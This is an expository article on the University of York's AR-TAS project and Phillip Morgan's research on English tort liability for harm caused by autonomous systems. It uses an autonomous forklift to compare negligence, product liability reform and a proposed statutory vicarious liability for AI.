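# AR-TAS legal research on tort liability for autonomous systems

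## The York programme and the tort law it starts from

Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) was a research project at the University of York about who is responsible for what autonomous systems do. Its members used "autonomous system" to mean one that makes decisions independently of human control, such as a driverless car or a robot that moves goods around a warehouse. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers worked on the project together. Phillip Morgan of York Law School led the legal work, which dealt mainly with tort law. Tort law covers civil wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which an injured person can claim compensation. Morgan asked whether English tort law can still compensate people when machines take over the work of employees.

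A forklift accident shows why it might not. An employee drives a forklift too fast around a corner in a warehouse, hits a worker and breaks her leg. If the company had already replaced the driver with an autonomous forklift, and it had taken the corner at the same speed and caused the same injury, the worker's legal position would be different.

### The project and its planned output

The University of York announced the award on 24 November 2021 in *Researchers to develop framework to determine legal and moral responsibilities* (2021). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national public funder of research, provided £700,000 over 30 months through its £33.7 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme (grant EP/W011239/1). UKRI's call for proposals (2021) had offered up to four grants of between £400,000 and £700,000, so York received the maximum. The call also set a start date of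 1 January 2022, so the grant was due to end at the end of June 2024.

Ibrahim Habli, a computer scientist who works on safety-critical systems, led the project. The University of York's *Project team* page lists his co-investigators as the software engineer John McDermid, the philosophers Paul Noordhof and Annette Zimmermann, and Morgan, who covered law. The other team members were the ethicist Zoe Porter, the safety engineer Philippa Ryan, and the research associate Joanna Al-Qaddoumi. The partners included a hospital trust in Bradford and the self-driving car company Wayve.

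The team planned to work at three levels. Philosophers and lawyers would first settle what "responsible" means. The team would then adapt methods from safety engineering to show that the responsibilities for a given system had been properly worked out, and finally turn the results into a procedure that engineers could follow. The main output was to be a "responsibility assurance case", modelled on the safety case, a document in which the makers and operators of dangerous equipment argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. Habli explained the comparison to the podcast host Sean Riley in May 2023, in *AI & Taking Responsibility*. He said that nobody can prove outright that a system is safe, or prove an allocation of responsibility, but a team can set out its argument and evidence.

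The argument has to establish that the "tracing and allocation of responsibility" is sufficient and complete, according to the University of York's *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS)* page. The university's *About the Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) project* defines tracing as following a system's decision back, as far as possible, to the decisions of designers, engineers, operators or users. It defines allocation as giving each of them a role and working out in advance who would be legally liable and morally responsible for which outcomes. For the autonomous forklift, such a document might name who set its top speed, who tested its sensors in poor light and who was responsible for taking it out of service after a near miss.

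In *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024), the team developed a notation for mapping who has which task. They tried it on the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and on a tool that predicts complications of diabetes. They left building an assurance-case framework around those maps to future work.

They also explained that, in litigation after an accident, lawyers can use such a document to find out where a risk arose and whose job it was to control it. But anyone who can show that they diligently followed good practice can argue that holding them liable would be unreasonable. A thorough assurance case could therefore help the worker identify the right defendant and give that defendant a good defence. It does not create a right to compensation where tort law gives none.

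### Morgan and the legal strand

Morgan was a Reader in Law when the project began and now holds the Chair of Private Law at York. He specialises in vicarious liability, in which one person, usually an employer, is liable for a tort committed by another, usually an employee. According to the University of York's *Professor Phillip Morgan* profile, the High Court of Australia, the Supreme Court of Ireland and the Court of Appeal of England and Wales have cited his work with approval. He has practised as a barrister, sits part-time as an employment judge, and is Law Lead of SAINTS, York's £8 million doctoral training centre on safe AI.

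The legal strand is most easily identified as the work on liability that either acknowledges the grant or is listed on the project's *Publications* page at the University of York. *What's my role?* and Morgan's chapter on driverless cars, *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* (2025), both acknowledge the grant. The page lists *The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*, which Morgan edited with Ernest Lim of the National University of Singapore. Morgan's chapter in the handbook, *Tort Law and AI* (2024), contains his main proposal for reform, a statutory version of vicarious liability for AI. The page also lists *Mind the Gaps* (2019), by Burton, Habli and colleagues, which predates the grant and is where most of the later argument first appears.

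*Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, by Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023, final version 2025), also belongs with these papers because seven of its eight authors were members of the AR-TAS team. Al-Qaddoumi contributed to the strand's conceptual work. She co-wrote both this paper and *What's my role?* with York Law School as her affiliation, and the latter has no other author from a law school.

### Three gaps

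An engineer from Bosch, a Bradford hospital doctor and four York academics, including Morgan, wrote *Mind the Gaps*. The paper distinguishes three problems that people tend to treat as one when they say that "nobody is responsible" for a machine.

The *semantic gap* is the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. Everyone intends that a forklift should not hit people, but it is hard to write down what counts as a person in every posture, kind of lighting and half-hidden position behind a pallet. Machine learning avoids having to write all this down, but the designers then have to show that what the system has learned matches what they meant. Burton and colleagues give the example of a vision system that rates an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human eye, the system rates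 the object as 26% likely to be a person and 67% likely to be a road sign.

The *responsibility gap* is a moral one. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, people deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. Ignorance that comes from carelessness does not excuse them. The engineers who built the forklift did not choose to have it take that corner at that speed, and may have been unable to foresee it.

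A *liability gap* arises when the normal conditions for making someone pay compensation are not met, so the person who was hurt bears the loss.

Burton and colleagues trace all three gaps to the same root causes: a complex and unpredictable environment, a complex and unpredictable system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. Their legal analysis shows that the transfer alone is enough to open the liability gap, because an autonomous forklift is not an employee, even if an engineer can read its every calculation. Complexity matters afterwards, when the victim looks for somebody else to sue and has to show what went wrong. Better engineering or more explainable AI could therefore help the victim with evidence without closing the gap.

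The size of the gap also depends on how much of the job the machine has taken over. One of the paper's case studies is a system that advises doctors on treating sepsis. If the doctor treats the patient negligently, the patient can sue as before. If the system's advice was bad but it was reasonable to rely on it, the doctor is not negligent, although a human colleague who gave the same advice might have been. The gap is narrower here than with the forklift because a doctor still decides how to treat the patient.

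### Four senses of "responsible"

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter and colleagues draw on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish four senses of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". A forklift and the company that runs it can be responsible in different senses.

| Sense | Meaning | The autonomous forklift | The warehouse company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A is a cause of O | Yes | Yes |
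| Role | A has tasks or duties that go with its role | Tasks only | Tasks, moral duties and legal duties |
| Legal liability | A must pay compensation or face punishment for O | No | Yes |
| Moral | O came about through A's voluntary agency, or A deserves blame for it | No | Yes |

The test for causal responsibility is deliberately easy to pass. Something counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. The forklift's speed qualifies, and the missing mirror at the corner and the manager's decision to save money on sensors might too. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility and a legal duty as necessary but not sufficient for legal liability. This separates whether a machine caused an accident from whether someone must pay for it, which people often confuse.

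Their worked example is a crewless cargo ship that loses contact with its remote operator, fails to recognise another vessel through cameras caked in salt, and collides with it, killing several of its crew. Tracing the collision-avoidance software's failure to a particular person or company may be extremely complicated, so the bereaved families may prefer the much easier claim against whoever designed or maintained the cameras. Liability can also fall on the wrong person because that person is easier to pursue. Porter and colleagues recall that after the Tempe collision the safety driver alone carried criminal liability, while Uber faced no charge despite well-documented engineering failures. They call the nearest human a "liability sink" when that person absorbs the liability for faults that others built in.

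The scheme is weakest on vicarious liability, the subject that interests Morgan most. Its conditions for civil liability are those of negligence, and vicarious liability appears only as a further type that it does not model. Yet an employer can be vicariously liable without having contributed to the accident, as Ryan and colleagues point out in *What's my role?*. Causation by the defendant is therefore not a necessary condition of every kind of liability.

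### The law of the forklift accident

With the careless driver at the wheel, the worker's claim is in negligence, the most widely used tort in the common law. She has to establish four things:

- the driver owed her a legal duty to take care;
- the driver breached it, by falling below the standard of a reasonable person doing the same job;
- the breach caused her injury;
- the injury is of a kind that falls within the scope of the duty.

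All of this is easy to show here. People who drive heavy vehicles near others owe them care, the driver was going too fast, and a broken leg is the sort of harm that careful driving is supposed to prevent. The injured woman does not have to show that the driver committed a crime, which usually requires a much higher degree of fault. Regulatory approval does not cancel liability in tort, so she could still bring a claim if a regulator had approved the forklift.

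The driver may have little money, however, so vicarious liability matters. It makes the company liable for the driver's tort if their relationship is of the right kind, as employment is, and the tort is closely enough connected with that relationship. Driving badly while doing a driving job easily meets the second condition. Both the driver and the company are then liable to her.

Vicarious liability is a form of strict liability, meaning that it does not depend on proof of the defendant's fault. The company is liable even if it hired, trained and supervised the driver well. Strict liability also exists outside employment, for instance for the producers of defective products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. But vicarious liability still requires somebody to have committed a tort, which in a case like this one means that the driver must have been careless.

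The worker could also accuse the company of carelessness of its own, perhaps because it put an untrained driver on the forklift. Burton and colleagues call this a direct duty claim. It is harder to win, because she must prove that the company itself owed her a duty and fell short of it. With a careless driver to point to, she rarely needs it. (If the company is also her own employer it owes her some further duties, which a visiting delivery driver hit by the same forklift could not rely on.)

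Without a driver, the claim fails at its first step. As Morgan puts it in his chapter on driverless cars, only persons can commit torts, whether they are natural persons (human beings) or legal persons (such as companies). An autonomous forklift is property, so it owes nobody a duty and cannot breach one. The company therefore has no tort to be vicariously liable for, even though the same movement would have been a tort with a human being at the controls.

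Lawyers who are much less worried than Morgan accept this rule. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, consulted in 2026 on a draft about harm from AI. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports the Taskforce's position that AI has no legal personality, so vicarious liability does not arise for what an AI system does. An employer could still be liable for an employee who used AI negligently. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final version largely kept this position, and the Taskforce expects existing contract and tort law to be flexible enough for the new cases. Morgan and the Taskforce therefore differ over how much the forklift's legal status harms the worker's prospects, not over the status itself.

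She can still try to show that the company was itself careless in choosing, maintaining or monitoring the machine, or she can sue the manufacturer in negligence or under the 1987 Act. If a person had been driving, she would have needed to prove only that the driver drove badly. This raises the question of whether her remaining claims give her as good a chance of being paid.

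## Where negligence and product liability claims break down

With no driver to blame, the injured worker might sue a person who was supervising the forklift, a business that built or used it, or its producer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 (the 1987 Act). Morgan discusses these claims in his chapter on driverless cars. Most of his points also fit the forklift, because that part of the chapter draws on his more general work on AI. He accepts that each claim can succeed, but argues that each is harder and more expensive to win than one against a careless driver.

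### The person who was watching

If the company employs someone to watch the forklifts from a control room and stop them in an emergency, the worker can sue that supervisor for careless supervision. The company is vicariously liable if she wins. She does not have this claim if the forklift is fully autonomous and has no supervisor.

Even where there is a supervisor, Morgan doubts that a claim against them is as strong as one against a driver. He relies on human factors research, which suggests that someone who only watches a vehicle may be less aware of what is happening around it than a driver, and may react more slowly. If the forklift sounds an alarm half a second before it hits the worker, perhaps nobody could stop it in time, although a driver would have slowed down well before the corner. If so, the supervisor was not careless and the claim fails.

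A court could in theory hold the supervisor liable anyway. English law already judges learner drivers by the standard of a competent driver, which many of them cannot meet. Morgan thinks a standard that no human being can reach would be much more objectionable. The worker could also argue that the company was careless to rely on a safeguard that could not work. But that is a direct duty claim, and she would have to prove what a reasonable warehouse company would have done about staffing and alarm times.

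The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe shows how little a supervisor may be able to do when an autonomous system fails. The test car repeatedly misclassified a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and did not predict her path. By the time it detected an imminent collision, the situation exceeded its design specifications, and the safety driver did not intervene quickly enough. The crash is a weaker example of a blameless supervisor, because US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. An English claim for careless supervision would probably have succeeded. Morgan is worried about the gap that arises when a supervisor is paying attention and still cannot react in time.

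Doctors who use AI tools have more time to think, but face a related problem. In the research behind *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), a white paper on how such tools affect clinicians, clinicians and patient representatives widely agreed that the clinician would be liable if the patient came to harm. The team, with Morgan as law lead, set up mock consultations in diabetes care and obstetrics, with real clinicians and actors as patients. They compared six arrangements, from no AI to a tool that talked directly to the patient.

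According to the white paper, this perception is correct under current law. Clinicians who reject a recommendation will have to justify their decision in court if things go wrong, and those who follow it remain responsible for the decision. The designers are unlikely to share liability, because the 1987 Act is so hard to apply to AI. The clinician then becomes what Porter and colleagues call a "liability sink". Until product liability changes, Lawton and colleagues want hospitals to use tools that give clinicians information, such as the risk of a complication, and to avoid those that recommend a treatment.

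The interviews are good evidence of what clinicians and patients believe, but the legal conclusion rests on the authors' own analysis and is too broad if taken literally. As *Mind the Gaps* accepted, a doctor who reasonably relies on a machine's bad advice is not negligent. In that case the clinician pays nothing, and the patient may be able to sue only the producer.

Lawton and colleagues want clinicians to remain liable but to share that liability with the businesses behind the tool. Dental Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) goes further and asks for clinicians and the NHS to be protected from the cost of claims when a defective AI product causes the harm. Dental Protection indemnifies dentists, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it also says patients should not have to wait longer for compensation.

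### Negligence by those who built or used the machine

If the supervisor is blameless, or there was none, the worker can try to claim against those who made, programmed or maintained the machine. Manufacturers, designers and repairers already owe a duty of care to people their products might injure. Morgan expects that programmers and those responsible for training data will owe similar duties, and that commercial users will have to monitor and maintain their machines. Proving that a duty exists is therefore rarely the main difficulty.

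She first has to work out whom to sue. One company may have built the forklift's body, another its control software and a third the learning system. Someone else may have supplied the training data or the latest update. The forklift may also exchange information with the warehouse's sensors and with other companies' machines.

She then has to prove breach by showing that the defendant fell below the standard of an ordinary competent practitioner in the same field. The evidence may be hard to get and extremely hard to understand. If the forklift's behaviour changed after delivery because it kept learning, the developer may have done everything a competent developer would do.

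Causation is the next problem. The usual test is whether the injury would have happened "but for" the breach. If the developer carelessly tested the forklift in too few poorly lit corridors, the worker has to show that proper testing would have revealed the fault and that fixing it would have prevented this collision. With a machine learning system, it may be very hard to say what a differently trained version would have done. Even if she proves this, the defendant can argue that a later event broke the chain of causation, such as someone hacking the forklift or unusual warehouse conditions that led it to learn unsafe behavior.

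Lawyers sometimes suggest *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") as a way around these difficulties, because it allows a court to infer carelessness from the accident. In a Victorian case, a barrel of flour fell from a window onto a man in the street, and the court did not make him prove how it fell. But the doctrine applies only if the thing that caused the injury was under the defendant's sole management and control. Where the developer updates the forklift remotely and the warehouse company maintains it, neither has sole control. Morgan concludes that the doctrine may help some victims but is not a complete solution.

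He acknowledges that autonomous machines can sometimes make fault easier to prove. A vehicle's accurate logs and camera footage may show that somebody else caused the accident. That would help the worker if a colleague had pushed a trolley into the forklift's path. It helps her less if the forklift made the mistake, because a recording doesn't explain why the forklift acted as it did.

Foreseeability is more open to dispute. A defendant in negligence is liable only for damage of a kind that was reasonably foreseeable at the time of the breach, and Morgan argues that complex systems may behave in ways that nobody could foresee. Sandy Steel, who writes on causation in private law, thinks foreseeability is less of a problem than people often say.

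Steel's view looks right for accidents like the worker's. The law asks whether the kind of damage was foreseeable, and the exact sequence of events matters much less. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy was burned when a paraffin lamp caused an explosion. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but he recovered compensation because burns were a foreseeable danger of the lamp. Similarly, anyone who builds a forklift can foresee that it might run into somebody. But unpredictability can defeat the worker's claim at the earlier stage of breach. If no competent developer could have anticipated the fault, the developer was probably not careless in failing to prevent it.

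### The Taskforce's more optimistic view

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the final version of its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026. According to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), the Taskforce is part of LawtechUK, a Ministry of Justice-supported initiative, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, chaired it. The Taskforce names six drafters: Matthew Lavy KC, Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick, Iain Munro, Isabel Barter and Jacob Turner. They consulted a wider group of academics and practitioners. Lavy also co-wrote the textbook that Morgan cites for his point about hacking and the chain of causation, so the two sides rely on much the same law.

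The statement does not bind courts, as Stevens & Bolton point out, and it covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. It may still carry weight. Tom Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, notes that courts and practitioners have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. (Whittaker was a member of the expert group for this one.)

Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports that the Taskforce concluded English law does not need a special liability regime for AI. The Taskforce answers pessimists most specifically on causation. According to Mills & Reeve, it sees no reason why courts could not use two established alternatives when the but-for test is impractical.

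A court could instead ask whether the defendant materially increased the risk of injury. The House of Lords did this in *Fairchild* (2002), where several employers had exposed workers to asbestos and nobody could tell which employer's fibres had caused their cancer. Judges have since been reluctant to extend this approach far beyond that disease, so a worker injured by an autonomous system could not count on it.

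The other is "material contribution to damage", which the Supreme Court recently endorsed in more general terms. It applies when several wrongdoers each contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway. For example, the manufacturer might carelessly leave a bug that makes the forklift take corners too fast, while the warehouse company carelessly lets the brakes wear out, and either fault would have been enough to break the worker's leg. Each defendant could say that the accident would have happened without its own mistake, so the worker would lose against both on the but-for test. Material contribution avoids that absurd result by allowing her to win.

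This does help her, but only after she has proved that the defendants were careless. If the manufacturer and the warehouse company both took reasonable care, there is no wrongful contribution for the doctrine to apply to. Morgan mainly worries that no one may have been careless, or that the victim cannot afford to find out who was. A more generous rule on causation solves neither problem.

The disagreement is partly about what makes the law adequate. The Taskforce asked whether existing principles can produce an answer when AI causes harm. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) suggests that the answers in negligence will depend heavily on the facts of each case. Morgan asks whether the worker is as well off as she would have been with a human driver, which she might not be even if English law had an answer for every case.

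Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was also less satisfied than the Taskforce. Its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the law as patchy and warns that some people harmed by AI will get no redress. The committee also thinks technology companies are too free to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. It was mainly concerned with privacy, discrimination and the right to a remedy, so its report supports Morgan's general concern more than his analysis of physical accidents.

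### The 1987 Act and the plans to change it

The 1987 Act should suit the worker better, because she does not have to prove that anyone was careless. She has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. She can then claim against the product's producer or importer, and sometimes its supplier. The warehouse company that was using the machine is usually none of these, so the Act rarely helps her claim against it.

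Morgan sees four main obstacles. One is that the Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity". A forklift counts, as does an update supplied on a physical medium such as a disk, but whether software sent over the internet counts is much less clear. If a separate company sent the faulty update over the internet, the worker may have no claim against that company under the Act.

She must also prove the defect by showing that the product's safety was "not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". Courts consider how the producer marketed the product and what people might reasonably do with it. Proving a defect in a complicated and opaque system can be difficult and expensive. It is also unclear whether an unpredictable action by a system that learns for itself would count as a defect.

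A producer also has a defence if the defect was not there when it supplied the product. This rule makes sense for a kettle, which changes little after it leaves the factory except by wearing out, but less for an autonomous forklift, which may receive new software every month and keep learning from the warehouse around it.

Finally, the state-of-the-art defence protects producers from liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time would not have allowed them to discover the defect. Courts interpret this narrowly, but Morgan thinks it could be important for machine learning, where some faults may be impossible to discover until an accident happens.

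Lawyers who act for claimants say the Act is already failing in ordinary cases. Hausfeld, a law firm that has called for reform, reports that claims under the Act are so difficult that victims are going back to negligence and contract, even though Parliament passed the Act to spare them the problems of those older claims.

The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, has taken up many of these complaints. It published a consultation paper on 8 October 2026, which is open for responses until 14 January 2027, and its *Product liability* page lists the main provisional proposals. The EU has already rewritten its rules in Directive 2024/2853, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive will apply to products that reach the market after that date, according to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched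 its first review of product liability law*.

| Obstacle under the 1987 Act | Law Commission's provisional proposal | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software may not be a "product" | Include software and AI systems, however the customer receives them | Includes software, however the customer receives it |
| The victim must prove the defect | A clearer test of defect; a presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" in cases of exceptional difficulty | Defendants must disclose evidence; courts presume a defect or causation in some cases |
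| The defect may arise after supply | Clarify liability for substantially modified products; update the defences for digital products | Manufacturers remain liable for defects from software and updates under their control |
| State-of-the-art defence | Keep it, with any updates that digital products need | Keeps it, but lets member states remove it in some circumstances |
| Few possible defendants | Add online marketplaces, fulfilment services and UK authorised representatives | Adds online marketplaces and businesses that substantially modify products |

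The Law Commission would also change the "long-stop", the rule that ends a producer's liability ten years after supply. The period would restart when the producer substantially modified the product, and would be 25 years for harm that was slow to appear. If a manufacturer sold a forklift in 2020 and rebuilt its control system in 2028, a worker injured in 2032 could still have a claim.

The change to the definition of a product would help victims most clearly. It would settle whether software is a product and make it harder for a company that sent out a dangerous update to argue that the Act did not apply. The presumption of defect could help just as much, but its reach is uncertain. It would apply only in cases of exceptional evidential difficulty, and the producer could rebut it. The state-of-the-art defence would survive, so a producer could still argue that nobody could have discovered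 the fault.

Some of the EU's rules would be more useful to the worker. Pinsent Masons note that the directive places new disclosure obligations on businesses facing claims, which matter when the defendant holds the logs and test results. Courts will also presume a defect when a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. But the directive does not apply in Great Britain. Northern Ireland, which still follows some EU rules on goods, will adopt it by the same deadline, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*. A worker in Belfast could soon have a better claim than one in York hurt by the same model of forklift.

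The directive does little for negligence claims. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for them in 2022, but abandoned it in 2025. The proposal would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, if they proved fault, allowed courts to presume that the fault had caused what the AI did.

Businesses are likely to resist a large shift in British law towards claimants, and Freshfields have already argued against one. The Law Commission does not expect to publish its final report until late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a new law. Until then, the worker has only the current 1987 Act.

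### Whether the claim is worth bringing

Even a claim that should succeed in law may cost too much to bring. In an ordinary road accident, courts use common sense to judge whether someone drove carelessly. The lawyers question the witnesses, rarely call experts, and usually settle before trial. This keeps costs low, which matters because most of these claims are small.

In a claim about the forklift's software, by contrast, an expert might have to study the logs, run simulations of the collision, identify the defect and answer the argument that nobody could have discovered it. If the worker's claim for a broken leg were worth £20,000 and the expert evidence cost £30,000, few lawyers would advise her to go ahead. If the accident had left her needing care for life, the same evidence might be worth paying for. The cost is therefore the biggest obstacle for people with modest injuries.

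Morgan supports this with the example of ordinary cars. Someone hit by a car can already sue its designer, or the maker of its brakes, if a fault in the car contributed to the accident. Victims almost never do, because suing the driver is much easier. When a car has no driver, they have to rely on these harder claims.

The Law Commission's presumption of defect would reduce the cost, since the worker might not have to prove exactly what was wrong with the forklift. But a manufacturer with its own experts could try to rebut the presumption, and she might then need an expert too. Hausfeld suggested a way for victims to bring claims together and share the expense, but the Law Commission's list of main proposals does not include a way to do this.

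The reforms would also not resolve the case that troubles Morgan most, in which nobody was careless and the machine was not defective. Suppose the autonomous forklift has far fewer accidents than human drivers do, but injures the worker by taking a corner too fast. A court might decide that the forklift is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and the worker would get nothing. A human driver who made the same mistake would still be liable despite twenty years without an accident.

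## Making businesses answer for AI as they do for employees

In *Tort Law and AI*, Morgan proposes "AI statutory vicarious liability", under which an Act of Parliament would make commercial users of AI liable for its conduct, much as employers are liable for employees. This would give the worker back the kind of claim she would have had against a human driver's employer. Without such an Act, a business reduces its vicarious liability each time it replaces an employee with a machine.

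### Tech-impartiality

Morgan bases the proposal on a principle he calls "tech-impartiality", which covers deterrence and victims' rights. Deterrence matters because businesses change their behaviour to avoid paying compensation. In his chapter on driverless cars, Morgan argues that tort law should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that exposes third parties to the same risk of legally recognised harm as the older method. If the new technology is safer or more dangerous, tort law may properly influence the choice between them. As for victims' rights, a business should not be able to weaken people's claims by switching to a new technology.

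An example with invented figures shows how a rule can fail on either count. Suppose the warehouse company can use human drivers or autonomous forklifts. Both cost the same to run, and both cause £100,000 of harm a year. With human drivers, the company pays £60,000 in compensation, because careless driving causes that much of the harm. The other £40,000 comes from accidents that even a careful driver could not have avoided, and the victims bear it themselves.

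If the company is liable for the autonomous forklifts only when it was itself careless, it might pay £10,000. Automating would then save it £50,000 a year in compensation without preventing any accidents. It could save money even if the forklifts were more dangerous than the drivers. If it always paid for a tenth of the harm, the forklifts would have to cause £600,000 of harm a year before it paid as much compensation as it did with the drivers. Victims would also be worse off, because they would bear £90,000 of the original £100,000 of harm (leaving aside any claims against the manufacturer).

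Strict liability for machines alone has the opposite effect. The company pays the full £100,000, so nobody's rights have become weaker, but automating now costs it an extra £40,000 a year in compensation. Even forklifts that caused only £70,000 of harm would cost it £10,000 more than human drivers, so it might reject a technology that would prevent almost a third of the harm.

| Company's liability for autonomous forklifts | Company pays | Victims bear | Effect of automating on the company's compensation bill |
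|---|---|---|---|
| Only for its own fault | £10,000 | £90,000 | Saves £50,000 |
| Strict liability for all harm | £100,000 | £0 | Adds £40,000 |
| As for a careless employee | £60,000 | £40,000 | No change |

Tech-impartiality does not settle how generous the law should be. Parliament could also treat the two methods equally by making the company strictly liable for its human drivers, so that it paid £100,000 either way. Morgan suggests considering this for road vehicles. For other work he stays closer to employers' existing liability, which would leave businesses that still rely on people unaffected.

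### How the new claim would work

The worker would sue the company using the forklift. She would have to show that the forklift's driving fell below the required standard and injured her, but not that anyone at the company or the manufacturer had been careless. If the standard were that of a careful driver, footage of the forklift speeding around the corner might be enough. She would not need an expert to explain the forklift's software, so the claim could be worth bringing even for a modest injury.

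The claim would still be narrower than strict liability for all harm. If the worker had stepped out from behind a pallet and no careful driver could have stopped in time, she would lose, as she would have against a human driver.

Morgan would limit the new liability to commercial settings. This fits the problem he starts from, the loss of claims against employers. Businesses can also spread the cost of accidents through insurance and prices, which private individuals may be unable to do. Morgan describes a similar distinction in early English motoring law. It applied strict liability to industrial steam vehicles, whose owners could spread losses through the enterprise, but required proof of fault against private motorists.

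The limit leaves some victims without help. If a homeowner carelessly runs over a neighbour's foot with a lawnmower, the neighbour can sue. But if the injury comes from a robot mower that the homeowner used sensibly, the neighbour faces much the same gap as the warehouse worker. Parliament would also have to decide whether "commercial" includes public services such as NHS hospitals.

A business might object that it knows less about the software than the developer does. It could try to recover some of the compensation from the developer, but only if the developer was also liable to the victim and the contract between the business and the developer allowed it. If nobody was careless and the product was not defective, the business would bear the loss. Employers are already in a similar position when a well-trained employee is momentarily careless, since the employee rarely has enough money to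 reimburse them.

### What counts as careless for a machine

The proposal depends on what standard a court applies to the machine. In his chapter on driverless cars, Morgan mentions two possible standards, that of a human driver and that of a "reasonable robot", a phrase he takes from the law professor Ryan Abbott.

Under the human standard, a court would ask whether a careful driver would have taken the corner at that speed. Judges already answer such questions without experts, and the company would face the same test whether it used human drivers or machines. It could still be liable for different amounts because, as Morgan points out, autonomous vehicles may cause accidents that a human driver would not. An autonomous forklift never gets tired, but it might mistake a crouching worker for a box. If most of its accidents were like that, a court might find that £90,000 of the £100,000 of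 harm came from driving that was careless by human standards. The company would then have a reason to keep its human drivers even though the machines were no more dangerous overall.

The human standard also works less well for tasks that no person does. A court can imagine how a careful person would drive a forklift, but not how one would coordinate the routes of 500 forklifts every second.

A reasonable robot standard would compare the forklift with other machines that do the same work. This could be worse for the worker than the human standard. If no forklift on the market could recognise someone crouching, the company might avoid liability for an accident that any careful driver would have prevented. But the standard could also be stricter. If similar forklifts used ceiling cameras to see around corners, a company whose forklift did not might be liable for an accident no human driver could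 have avoided. Both sides would need experts on what other machines can do, which would bring back much of the cost that the new claim is supposed to remove.

Abbott himself uses the phrase for a different purpose. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) explains that Abbott would hold people to the standard of a reasonable robot once machines are safer than people. He aims to discourage people from doing the work and encourage automation. Tech-impartiality allows this because people and machines would no longer pose equal risks. But a human driver could then be negligent for failing to do something no person can do, and Morgan objects to a similar standard for people who supervise machines.

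For the forklift, the human standard is better because it preserves the claim the worker would have had against a driver and is cheaper to apply. A reasonable-robot standard makes more sense for work that people have never done, where there is no earlier claim to preserve.

### Animals, children, slaves and funds

*Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*, Lim and Morgan's introduction to the handbook, explains that Morgan also considered rules based on liability for animals, children and slaves, as well as no-fault funds. He prefers statutory vicarious liability because it is tech-impartial. Applying the alternatives to the forklift shows how they can fall short of that principle.

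Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is generally liable for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful. A similar rule for forklifts would make automation more expensive than equally dangerous human work. Huberman rejects the comparison with wild animals because autonomous machines are not unusually dangerous and may be safer than the people they replace. For ordinary animals such as dogs, liability under the Act depends partly on what the keeper knew about the animal. A similar rule would not help the worker much if the forklift had never behaved dangerously before.

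Parents in England are not vicariously liable for their children's torts. They are liable only if they were careless themselves, for instance by failing to supervise a child. A similar rule for AI would give the worker only the direct duty claim she already has. The comparison with children is more useful for causation. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a child's independent act does not usually break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm. By analogy, a careless developer should not escape liability just because the AI acted autonomously.

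The comparison with slaves comes from Roman law, in which an owner could either pay for a slave's wrongdoing or hand the slave over to the victim. Under the same rule, the warehouse company could give a worker who needed lifelong care a second-hand forklift instead of paying compensation.

A no-fault fund would pay the worker without requiring proof that a person or machine had been careless. New Zealand compensates people for most accidental injuries this way. But a fund only for AI accidents would treat her better than a colleague injured by a careful human driver. The fund's effect on safety would depend on who paid for it. If every business paid the same levy, the company with the most dangerous forklifts would have little financial reason to improve them.

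Parliament could instead make AI systems legal persons, so that they could commit torts themselves. The Law Commission raised this possibility in a 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law, but did not recommend it. Kelvin Low, Wan Wai Yee and Wu Ying-Chieh argue against it in the handbook. Lim and Morgan summarise their chapter as arguing that comparisons between AI systems and companies are superficial. Company law separates a company's assets from those of its owners, but AI systems do not need this separation in the same way, and it could encourage owners to take risks at other people's expense. For example, the warehouse company might set up each forklift as a legal person with £500 in its bank account. The worker could sue the forklift, but it would have only £500 to pay her. Morgan's proposal avoids this problem because the company itself would be liable.

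### Is the machine an agent or a tool?

Daniel Seng and Tan Cheng Han, who also contributed to the handbook, think treating AI as an agent is a mistake. They argue that AI systems are instruments of the people and companies that use them, and that this view places the right duties on developers and operators. Lim and Morgan note that this conflicts with Morgan's approach.

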